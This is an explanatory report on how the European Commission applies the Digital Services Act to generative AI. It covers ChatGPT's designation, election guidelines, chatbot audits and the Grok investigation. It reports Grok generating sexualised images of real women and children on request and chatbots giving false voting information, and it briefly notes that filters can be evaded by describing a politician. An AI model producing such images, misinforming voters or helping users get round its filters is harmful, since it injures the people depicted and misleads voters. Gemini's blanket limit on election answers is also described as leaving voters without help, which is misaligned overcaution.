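# DG CONNECT's enforcement of the Digital Services Act on generative AI risks

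## What the Digital Services Act requires and which AI services it covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or spread information supplied by their users, or that help people find information on the web. It sets out procedures and duties of care, and leaves other EU and national laws to define which content is illegal. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its definitions mentions generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. Much of the enforcement work on generative AI has consisted of fitting these systems into categories that legislators wrote for social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

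The European Commission supervises the largest services itself, through its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). DG CONNECT's enforcement teams send requests for information, run investigations and prepare the Commission's decisions. Every member state also has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that supervises smaller services and helps the Commission supervise the large ones established in its country. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is the coordinator for ChatGPT, Google Search, Bing and X. DG CONNECT also houses the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), so one department has powers under both laws over companies such as OpenAI. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points to a weakness in this design, which is that the Commission is a political body and no independent agency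 shields its enforcement teams from US trade pressure.

The Digital Services Act sets duties in tiers, starting with a basic set for every intermediary. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have additional duties, and online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, have further ones. The strictest tier applies only to very large online platforms and very large online search engines, the "designated services". The threshold for this tier is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found no reason to change it.

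Designation starts with the companies' own user figures. Article 24(2) requires every online platform and search engine to publish its average monthly EU users at least every six months, and Article 24(3) lets the Commission or a national authority require the company to explain its calculation. Once the figure reaches 45 million, the Commission adopts a designation decision under Article 33, and the extra duties apply four months after it notifies the company. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did for the pornographic platform Stripchat on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. To be designated, a service must also meet the legal definition of an online platform or search engine. Reddit and Roblox easily meet it, but for an AI service this is the main difficulty in designation.

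### The yearly cycle of a designated service

A designated service begins by assessing its systemic risks under Article 34. The article lists the kinds of harm:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights;
- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

For each risk, the provider examines how the service's design, algorithms and users' behaviour contribute to it, and how severe and probable the harm is. Article 35 then requires the provider to mitigate the risks it has found. It may change the interface, terms of use, moderation or algorithms, and the article's examples include prominent marking of deepfakes. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks at least once a year, at the provider's expense, whether the provider has met its obligations.

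Article 40 also lets vetted outside researchers request data to study systemic risks and assess whether the mitigation measures are adequate. A wider group, including researchers at non-profit bodies, may use data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), AlgorithmWatch, for example, is using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, draw readers away from news sites.

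Under Article 42, the provider sends its risk report to the Commission and to its national coordinator on completion. Article 42(4) sets the outer limit for publication at three months after the provider receives its audit report, although the second yearly risk report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body in which the coordinators and the Commission work together, describes publication as also due without undue delay. An outside reader may see a risk assessment a year or more after DG CONNECT did.

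The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a risk assessment every year and also before a provider deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on its risks. The second kind, the ad hoc risk assessment, matters more for generative AI. Without it, a platform that adds an image generator in March and reports in August would operate for five months with an assessment that didn't cover the generator. The law does not define "critical impact", so the provider judges first whether a feature qualifies, and the Commission can contest that judgement afterwards. It is doing so with X, which left its chatbot Grok out of its risk reports.

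### Two ways in for generative AI

An AI system may be a feature of a service that the Commission has already designated. The leading cases are Microsoft's Copilot in the Bing search engine and Grok in the social network X. Bing reports 119 million monthly EU users and X 115.1 million, according to the Commission's supervision list. Nobody has to count the chatbot's users or decide what kind of service it is, and each company's risk assessment must cover whatever it builds into the designated service. The Board's report of July 2026 treats generative AI in the same way, as a factor that aggravates risks on designated services. It mentions sexual deepfakes, predominantly of women and minors, and chatbots' possible effects on minors' mental well-being.

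An AI service can also qualify in its own right. The Commission wrote in its November 2025 report that AI systems may themselves be online platforms or search engines, and would then face the strictest duties if they reached the threshold. A Commission source told the news agency Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine, but that the conclusion would have been different if it had been inside a social network, as Grok is (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). The same model can therefore be covered as part of a platform, as a search engine, or not at all, depending on the product around it.

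### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for ChatGPT search, its web search feature, rather than for ChatGPT as a whole. The early counts were below the threshold, at 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 the company reported 120.4 million. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that an assessment had begun and, according to Euronews (2025), said the Commission had to decide such questions case by case. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that she aimed to finish in the first quarter. But the Commission was still assessing the service when OpenAI reported about 159 million users in late April, according to Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives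 questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026). The Commission made the designation on 31 August 2026, based on a declared figure of 159.1 million. That was three and a half times the threshold, and the designation came ten months after the first count above it.

The question in designating ChatGPT was whether it met the definition of an online search engine, not whether it was large enough. Article 3(j), in the text the Council of the European Union published, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject, searches "in principle, all websites" (or all those in one language), and returns results "in any format" containing information related to the request. The Commission publicly explained how ChatGPT meets this definition in two sentences of that day's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under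 Digital Services Act*. It wrote that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is "hence" a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission had not published the decision itself.

The DSA does not define "hybrid service". The Commission had used the term in its 2025 report for Shein, which began as a retailer and later let other traders sell on its site. It reasoned similarly about Zalando, a fashion retailer whose shop shows its own goods beside those of other sellers. Zalando challenged its designation and lost before the EU's General Court on 3 September 2025. Because the company could not tell which of its users had seen other sellers' offers, the court allowed the Commission to count all its users. The principle carries over reasonably well: a product that performs a regulated function is still covered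 by the law even if it also performs unregulated ones.

The best argument for calling ChatGPT a search engine is the wording of Article 3(j), which covers results in "any format". Any natural reading of that phrase that includes a list of ten links also includes a paragraph with citations. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that ChatGPT search draws on third-party search providers, that publishers can opt in or out of its results with the same kind of tags they use for Google, and that users can make it their browser's default search. ChatGPT can still meet the requirement to search "in principle, all websites" when some sites opt out, since Google too indexes only a fraction of the web. The paper also cites recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches all websites and merges the results into a single answer as a way of providing an online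 search engine. The recital is not binding and belongs to a later law, but it shows that the same legislators had this case in mind. Verfassungsblog adds that the Commission had already put substance over form in December 2025, when it decided who counted as the "provider" of X.

However, the DSA applies only to intermediary services (Article 2(2)), and Article 3(g) recognises only three kinds: transmission, caching and hosting. All three handle information that somebody else provides. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a generative model falls outside hosting because the model produces the text, not the user. They relied on an EU court ruling that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position, and writing content departs further from neutrality than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do supply prompts, and that ChatGPT stores them at the users' implied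 request. This is the weaker part of their case, because by that reasoning almost any website that keeps a history would be a host.

Google Search and Bing do not fit neatly into the three kinds of intermediary service either, but the Commission designated both in 2023, and Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service. Anyone who accepts that for Google has little reason to reject it for ChatGPT when it searches the web. The point about authorship still holds when the model answers from its training alone, without drawing on a website.

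Others object to the cost. Verfassungsblog, which favours designation, quotes estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform and warns that such sums may entrench the largest firms. It also includes the economic effects of chatbots, such as the loss of visitors to news sites, in its legal case for designation. Under Article 33, however, designation depends on the type of service and the number of users, not on cost or economic effects. The economic effects become relevant later, when the provider assesses its risks.

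OpenAI has not contested the designation. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and reports that OpenAI was preparing to comply. The concession mentions only ChatGPT search, whereas the Commission designated ChatGPT.

### Chat without search, and the services left outside

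Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that 46% of ChatGPT prompts triggered a search, so most use of ChatGPT may not involve search. Whether the strictest duties cover the other prompts depends on the phrase "related systems" in Article 34(1), which extends a service's risk assessment to such systems. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". It has not said publicly whether chat without search counts as a related system.

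A teenager might talk to ChatGPT about self-harm for weeks without triggering a web search. OpenAI must assess and reduce that risk if the designation covers the whole product, or if chat is a related system of the search engine. If the designation covers search alone, most of that conversation falls outside it. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a related system but consider the question open, noting that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They argue that even if only search is covered, an honest assessment has to examine how OpenAI trained the model and how it selects and ranks sources, because the same general-purpose model writes the answers in both modes.

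That fallback would catch biased or false answers about an election but would do less about harms from long, intimate conversations. The related-system reading is still more convincing, because the Snapchat comparison is weak. Sending a private message and publishing a post are separate acts by the user, whereas ChatGPT often runs a search without the user asking for one, in the same window and partway through an exchange. No decision or judgment has tested the point.

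It is similarly unclear which users to count. Article 3(q) defines an active recipient of a search engine as someone who has submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" on its interface. OpenAI counts only users of its search features. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, since the model can search at any moment. ChatGPT exceeds the threshold of 45 million EU users under either method, but a rival with 60 million EU users, only half of whom ever trigger a search, would exceed it only if all users counted.

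ChatGPT may also be a platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and publish them for anyone with an account. Lorente and Gardhouse argue convincingly that this amounts to storing and spreading user content. The Commission has designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, and the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown.

Beyond ChatGPT, the Commission's list of 28 designated services contained no other standalone chatbot and no image generator on 6 November 2026. The law covers Google's AI Overviews through Google Search, and Grok through X, but neither Google's Gemini app nor the separate Grok app is designated separately. An assistant with live web search is the obvious next candidate once it reports 45 million EU users, as the law firm Burges Salmon warns clients in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. A chatbot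 that never searches the web is much harder to include. Lorente and Gardhouse would include it because, they argue, a model trained on much of the internet functions as an index, but Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, and a model that recalls patterns from its training isn't searching websites.

An image generator that returns a picture only to the person who requested it neither searches the web nor distributes anything to the public, however many users it has. Adding a public gallery would bring it closer to being a platform. Without one, its output enters the strictest tier only when somebody posts it on a designated service, and that service, not the tool's maker, must then deal with it. The Commission has acknowledged that advances in generative AI may require it to revisit the categories in its next evaluation of the law, due by 17 November 2027.

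### When the duties begin

OpenAI's deadline is the end of December 2026, or possibly the first days of January 2027. According to the notice on DG CONNECT's website, the European Commission gave the companies four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August end on 31 December, but the Commission has not published the exact day on which it notified OpenAI. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gave the end of December as the deadline. PYMNTS gave the end of January 2027, which is too late.

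In early December 2026, the strictest duties therefore do not yet bind OpenAI, although the general obligations for search engines already do. OpenAI has published no systemic risk report under the DSA. The November version of its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page has a form for reporting illegal content, links to transparency reports, and a new user count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, but no risk assessment. The first assessment is due to DG CONNECT when the strictest duties begin to apply. The public may have to wait until early 2028 to see it if OpenAI uses all the time that Articles 37 and 42 allow.

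## Reducing the election risks of generative AI: the 2024 guidelines

Article 35 requires a designated service to reduce the risks it has found, but does not specify how to do so when, for example, a chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) provide that detail for elections. The Commission issued them under Article 35(3), which lets it recommend measures against specific risks, taking into account their effect on fundamental rights. It published the text on 26 March 2024, after a consultation that drew 77 replies, according to *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (Lacourt, 2024), and formally adopted it on 26 April (Lewis Silkin, 2024). Companies therefore had the final version for just under six weeks before voting for the European Parliament began on 6 June, although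 the guidelines recommend that measures be running one to six months before an electoral period.

The guidelines are not binding, but Article 35(1) still requires measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. In its press release, quoted by Lacourt, the Commission went further and said that services which depart from the guidelines "must prove to the Commission that the measures undertaken are equally effective". The adopted text does not include that sentence. To fine a company, the Commission would have to establish that its measures fell short of Article 35, and a skipped recommendation would not be enough. The press release is still a fair guide to how a dispute would begin. DG CONNECT would ask why the company left a measure out, and the company would struggle to answer without test results of its own.

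### Services that can create content

The Commission recommends that services whose users can create deceptive synthetic content have seven measures "in place", and that services on which users can spread it "consider" five others. Both sets apply only as far as technically feasible. A social network with its own image generator falls under both, whereas ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, falls mainly under the first.

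Under the guidelines, providers should make generated content detectable so that other services can recognise fakes their users would miss. They can use watermarks (patterns hidden in the image or sound itself), metadata (a description stored in the file), cryptographic proof of origin, or logs and fingerprints of what the system produced. The Commission considers this particularly important for content about candidates and parties. Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and a platform may strip it when processing an upload. Watermarks survive more editing, but not all of it, and neither method helps when the maker of a generator adds no mark.

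For chatbots, the Commission recommends basing election answers as far as possible on reliable sources, such as the electoral authority, and quoting them accurately. This works well when the source is clear. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models passages about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked where each party stood. A panel of smaller models scored the answers for faithfulness, impartiality and suitable confidence. On the German material, the average score was 97% with a clear passage. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one. Connecting a chatbot to the electoral authority's website should therefore improve answers about polling hours more reliably than answers about what a divided party wants.

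Providers should also show the sources behind an answer, warn users about possible errors and suggest that they check. Sources help only if they support the answer and somebody opens them. Warnings seem to help even less. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), an audit by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found that ChatGPT and Gemini often included a disclaimer that they could not calculate an exact match between a voter and a party, then gave percentages anyway. The auditors suggest that the disclaimer may even have made the numbers more credible.

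The Commission recommends that providers red-team a system before release, with internal teams and outside experts trying to make it misbehave. It also recommends releasing the system in stages, then measuring the accuracy of its election answers and continuing to monitor them. The checks after release matter more, since a test in January cannot cover a party that registers in March or a new model that the provider introduces in April.

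The last measure on this list is filtering, in which the provider blocks prompts that break its election rules. Users can get around a filter by describing a politician instead of naming one. A filter can also block legitimate questions. In 2024 Google limited Gemini's answers to election questions in the EU and elsewhere, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections*. That avoids errors, but a voter who asks when the polls close gets no help unless the refusal includes a link.

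Such links fall under a separate recommendation that designated services in general should give users official information on how and where to vote, through panels, pop-ups, search results or links to the electoral authority. A panel does little good if a chatbot answer shown beside it contradicts it.

### Services that can spread content

The main recommendation for these services is to label deepfakes clearly. Platforms should give users a tool for labelling their own uploads, test whether people notice the labels, and keep the label on when others share the post. They should also look for watermarks and metadata, and work with AI companies to make sure they can read these marks. People who want to deceive do not label their uploads, so platforms have to detect deepfakes from marks that may be gone. The Commission also asks for the label to persist only "on the platform", so a labelled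 video loses its label when somebody saves it and posts it elsewhere.

Platforms should also write and enforce terms that "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI content with false information about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities. They should share such content with fact-checkers. Platforms need to act quickly, because a fake they demote after two days may already have reached most of its audience. The last recommendation is media literacy campaigns on generative AI, which work too slowly to help with a fake in the final week before an election.

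For political advertising, the Commission recommends real-time labels that remain when an advertisement is shared, a searchable public archive of advertisements, and information about who paid. Advertisers should be able to mark AI-generated material, and the platform's advertising policy should require them to. A platform that bans political advertising needs a way to verify that the ban is working. These measures depend on identifying an advertisement as political, so an advertiser who conceals its political nature avoids both the label and the archive. The archives also need improvement. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that the Commission called for evidence in November 2026 for technical guidelines on them.

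### An example: six weeks before a national vote

Suppose a designated social network has a chatbot and an image generator, and a member state will elect its parliament in six weeks, after a four-week campaign. If the campaign counts as the electoral period, the network should have had the measures running for at least two weeks already.

Staff who know the country and its language first list what could go wrong. The chatbot could give the postal voting deadline from the previous election or leave out a new party. The image generator could produce a photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, and the network's recommender system could show it to a million people overnight. The staff also record how many users the service has in the country and what manipulation has occurred on it there before. If the company plans to launch a video generator before the vote, it probably needs an ad hoc risk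 assessment for that too, though postponing the launch would be simpler.

The changes follow from the list. The chatbot now answers questions about voting procedure from the electoral authority's pages and links to them. The image generator blocks requests for photorealistic pictures of candidates but still draws caricatures, because the Commission asks companies to give particular consideration to parody and satire. The generator also watermarks every image it makes, and the network detects the watermark when an image is uploaded and adds a visible label.

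The company then runs its tests. Every day, staff put 200 questions to the chatbot in each official language and compare its answers with the authority's. They agreed beforehand to switch the chatbot to showing only the official link if it makes more than two errors about voting procedure. Outside testers spend a week trying to make fake photographs of candidates. Engineers crop, compress and screenshot 500 of the generator's own images, upload them, and find that the network still labels 300. Because it misses the other 200, the company also needs fact-checkers and user reports to catch altered images from its own tool.

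The company keeps the questions, the answers, the model versions and the reasons for each decision. Without these records, DG CONNECT could not later establish how the chatbot behaved in week three.

A fake photograph of a candidate appears ten days before the vote. It was made with another company's tool and has no watermark. Staff follow an incident procedure that senior managers have approved and rehearsed. They send the picture to fact-checkers, label it after five hours and record how many people had seen it by then.

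The measures stay in place for at least a month after the election. The company then reviews whether it met its own targets, how far the content it acted on had spread, and how quickly it responded. The Commission asks for the distribution of response times as well as the average, since an average of five hours can hide a case that took three days. The company should publish a version of this review.

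### What audits and stress tests can show

Chatbots were giving wrong answers about voting before the guidelines existed. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, put 400 questions to four chatbots in ten languages between 11 and 14 March 2024, according to a news report carried by Nordot. Its *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* reports that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each gave 27 wrong or partly wrong answers out of 100. The errors included false registration dates, invented details about postal voting and irrelevant links. The test ended twelve days before the Commission published its guidelines, so these figures are a baseline.

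The more recent Liberties audit, from March 2026, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini before Hungary's parliamentary election. It used five sets of political views, each exactly matching one party's positions. Each chatbot received each set ten times with a request for voting advice and ten times with a request for percentage matches, for a total of 200 observations. The preliminary report covers the two leading parties. Given the views of the governing party, Fidesz, Gemini identified it in all ten runs and ChatGPT in five. Given those of the main opposition party, Tisza, Gemini identified it once and ChatGPT never did. In half of its runs, ChatGPT named a small party, the Democratic Coalition, as the closest match. Percentage matches also varied widely between identical prompts, with one party at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another.

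Ten runs are enough to show a ten-to-one gap, but not to measure smaller differences. Few voters would also paste a complete set of party positions into a chatbot. A larger problem for judging the guidelines is that neither ChatGPT nor the Gemini app was a designated service in March 2026, and the guidelines are only "a source of inspiration" for services without that designation. The audit therefore shows what chatbots do without the duty to mitigate risks, and may be most useful as a baseline for ChatGPT once that duty applies.

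Forum AI's study of May 2026 covers more ground but is no closer to testing the guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. That is far worse than the scores in *Polistemics*, probably because Peters and colleagues usually gave the models the relevant passage, which voters don't do when they ask a question. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor by the rating company NewsGuard, in which ten leading chatbots returned false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

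The most direct evidence about designated services concerns the spread of content. Under the Rapid Response System, part of the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, fact-checkers and researchers flag election content and platforms review it as a priority. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted* (2026) describes a test during Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which researchers flagged posts that appeared to break the platforms' own rules. Platforms acted on half of all flagged items. They also acted on half of the AI-generated ones, but only YouTube and TikTok took any action on these. Platforms acted on 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation. The researchers also found that platforms did little to direct users to authoritative sources.

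These results are poor, given that the guidelines had been out for more than a year. They do not prove a breach, since platforms do not have to act on every flag and the researchers may have misread some of the rules. But a company that ignores most flags about electoral disinformation should have to explain what it does instead.

One way to test whether the guidelines worked would be to ask the same designated chatbot the same questions before and after a change. Another would be to post identical marked images on several platforms and count how many are labelled. Either would be a better test than counting deepfakes, because a low count could mean that filters and labels stopped them, that campaigners never tried to use them, or that detectors missed them.

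The Commission planned a stress test before the 2024 European elections, according to a report on Nordot. Such a test can show whether companies and authorities reach the right people quickly, but not whether a chatbot's answers are correct. The Commission also offers to review a company's measures before and after an election if the company volunteers. The Commission states in the guidelines that its feedback is based on what the company supplies and is not a full assessment of compliance. Companies write the post-election reviews themselves, and these are most useful when they include raw counts that an outsider can compare with an audit.

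### Objections and replies

In *Indefinitions and good intentions*, Zara criticises the guidelines for leaving terms undefined, and the text supports this. The Commission describes deepfakes in some detail but does not define "disinformation", "misleading" or "biased", and it qualifies the AI measures with "to the extent technically feasible". Its answer is that the right measures depend on the service and its risks, and that its understanding of Article 35 may change with experience. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility in the choice of measures, but it is less convincing for the central terms, because two companies could follow the same recommendation and treat the same post in opposite ways.

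There is also no published test of compliance. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch complained about the draft, saying that risk assessments lacked both transparency and guidelines. In 2026, Peters and colleagues still found no standardised audit for political chatbots. The Commission welcomes outside assessments and asks companies to set measurable targets, but each company chooses its own, so one can report success against a standard that another would fail.

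The objection about free speech is more serious, because much false or misleading speech about elections is legal. The Commission replied, in material published with its 2026 draft revision, that the guidelines are content-neutral, "making no suggestion or request to delete lawful content". The 2024 text fits that description only loosely. It lists removal among the ways to enforce a platform's rules on election falsehoods, and it discusses "legal but harmful" AI content that a provider may decide to remove. The company makes that decision and should first assess the effect on free expression, including parody and satire. Still, a company that fears a fine has a reason to remove too much. Labels and links to official information carry less of that risk, so they are the better first choice for lawful content.

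### Supplements and the 2026 revision

In 2025 the European Board for Digital Services and the European Commission supplemented the guidelines with a toolkit for the national coordinators, which collects methods the coordinators had piloted in their own elections. In April 2026 the Commission began preparing a further supplement, guidance on the use of AI in elections, under the European Democracy Shield, its programme against foreign interference and disinformation. *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes this guidance as leading to voluntary commitments by political actors, so it would address the campaigns that make AI content as well as the platforms that carry it.

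A special committee of the European Parliament called for binding tools and stronger sanctions in June, according to the Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). The full Parliament adopted the committee's report on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026).

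On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision of the guidelines and gave the public two weeks to comment. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists labels that stay on deepfakes when they are shared among the "new safeguards", but the 2024 text already recommended them. The demand to remove illegal deepfakes of candidates quickly is more specific than before. Platforms would also test their recommender systems for manipulation before every national election and keep a record of changes made to them in the preceding six months.

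The most useful change for an enforcer is a 30-day deadline for reporting after an election. Platforms would tell the Commission and national authorities how they had reduced the risks, and would publish a version of the report. The 2024 guidelines recommend a review but set no date for it. A fixed date would let DG CONNECT compare several companies' accounts of the same election while logs and memories are fresh. The consultation closed on 23 November, and the 2024 guidelines apply until the Commission adopts the new ones.

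## From information request to decision: Bing, Grok and deepfake scam advertisements

The election guidelines rely largely on what companies choose to record and report. When DG CONNECT suspects a breach, it can demand the records, usually starting with a request for information under Article 67.

### The steps and what each one proves

In a simple request, the Commission asks a company questions and sets a deadline. It cannot fine the company for not replying, but it can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer is missing or inadequate, the Commission can demand the information by a binding decision, and can then penalise the company for not replying. According to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the fine can reach 1% of a company's yearly income or global turnover, and the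 Commission can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €100 million, plus up to about €1.4 million for each day of delay. Neither kind of request shows that the company did anything wrong.

A retention order requires a company to keep documents it might otherwise delete, but does not establish that the company broke the law. The European Commission's enforcement log lists a retention order for TikTok in December 2024, over the Romanian elections, and one for X in January 2025. These orders are especially useful with AI systems, because a company can replace a model or rewrite a filter within days, and the old version may be needed as evidence.

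Formal proceedings under Article 66 begin an in-depth investigation, with further information requests, interviews and inspections. Once they open, national regulators lose their DSA powers over the suspected breach, so no national coordinator can step in if the Commission moves slowly.

The Commission can order interim measures when it cannot wait for a final decision. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok's app, and announced that it intended to impose such measures. This threat led TikTok to suspend the disputed features within two days, and in August the Commission accepted binding commitments from the company without having to prove a breach.

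In preliminary findings, the Commission states for the first time which rules it believes the company broke and why. The company may read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. A company can also offer commitments. If the Commission makes them binding, they settle the points they cover without a finding of breach. AliExpress settled some points this way in June 2025, and the Commission issued preliminary findings against it the same day. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026.

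Only a non-compliance decision establishes a breach, and the EU courts can still annul it. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for the company in the example above. It sets the amount according to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach.

### The generative AI requests of 2024

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent questions about generative AI to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Bing and Google Search. Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* reports that answers were due by 5 April for the questions on elections and by 26 April for the rest. The Commission asked how each service was reducing the risks of false chatbot answers, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It also asked for internal documents on subjects including illegal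 content, gender-based violence, minors, mental well-being, personal data and intellectual property. The questions covered both making and spreading AI content, so a platform without an image generator still had to explain what it did about deepfakes made with other companies' tools.

The Commission published follow-ups to two of the eight services. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) describes its request to X on 8 May for more detail. X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven. The Commission also asked for X's risk assessments of generative AI's effects on elections, illegal content and fundamental rights. X had until 17 May to answer the questions on moderation staff and AI, and until 27 May to answer the rest.

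The Commission found that Bing's first reply had left out internal documents and data. On 17 May it used the stronger form of request, a binding decision, to demand them from Microsoft by 27 May, ten days before voting for the European Parliament began. The demand concerned Copilot in Bing and Image Creator, the search engine's image generator. The Commission said it suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA over false answers, deepfakes and the manipulation of voters.

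The Commission has published no outcome for Bing. By 6 November 2026 its log listed only one later action against the search engine, a request from September 2025. That request concerned financial scams, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information under Digital Services Act* (2025). Microsoft (2025) wrote in its Bing transparency report that it had launched Microsoft Copilot as a separate consumer service on 1 October 2024, and it reported data on Copilot in Bing only up to 30 September. The Commission can still investigate what Bing did in spring 2024, but the separate chatbot is not a designated service.

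The log does not link any later step against Google Search, YouTube, Snapchat or TikTok to the March questions either. It is also incomplete, since it omits a request about Grok that the Commission sent to X in September 2025. Bing may have satisfied the Commission, or the Commission may have dropped the matter or continued it in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, and other companies cannot learn from Bing's answers what an adequate risk assessment for a chatbot looks like.

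### Grok: the case and the articles at issue

Grok has its own public account on X. Users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress real women and children. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

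The Commission's information request of 19 September 2025 included questions about antisemitic posts that Grok had written that summer. The Commission also ordered X to keep documents relating to Grok (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). On 26 January 2026, it opened formal proceedings (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán helped prepare the case and takes part in it.

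The full press release, which IT-Online reprinted, cites Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Under Article 34, the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. Under Article 35(1), it is examining whether X did enough to reduce those risks. Under Article 42, which contains reporting duties, it is investigating whether X carried out an ad hoc risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions and sent the Commission the report.

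The missing assessment should be the easiest of these points to prove, because it depends on whether a report dated before the launch exists. Judging whether a filter was "effective" requires tests and expert argument. X could still argue that it did not need an ad hoc assessment because nobody expected Grok to have a "critical impact" on its risks. That argument would be difficult to maintain for the image functions of late 2025, which followed the antisemitic posts and two years of questions from the Commission, but easier for the early text functions of 2024. The Commission therefore needs to establish when X launched each function and what X knew at the time.

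On the same day, the Commission extended its older case against X, open since December 2023, to cover all systemic risks from the recommender system, which selects the posts each user sees. X had announced that it would base this system on Grok. According to PPC Land, the new design, whose code X published on 20 January 2026, replaces hand-written ranking features with a model's predictions. Investigators will therefore learn less from the code about why a post spread than they would have before. DG CONNECT will need logs and controlled tests, such as comparing how the system ranks the same posts for accounts with different histories.

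### The estimate of 23,000 images of children

The most widely quoted figure in the case comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model, which Red Hot Cyber identifies as GPT-4.1-mini, scored each image for sexual content, photorealism and the likely presence of a minor. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that researchers then checked the suspected images of children by hand.

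They found 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5% of the sample. Applying that share to the total gives 23,338, the figure in the CCDH table that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces. With 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The manual check removed false alarms but could not find children the model had missed, which may make the estimate too low.

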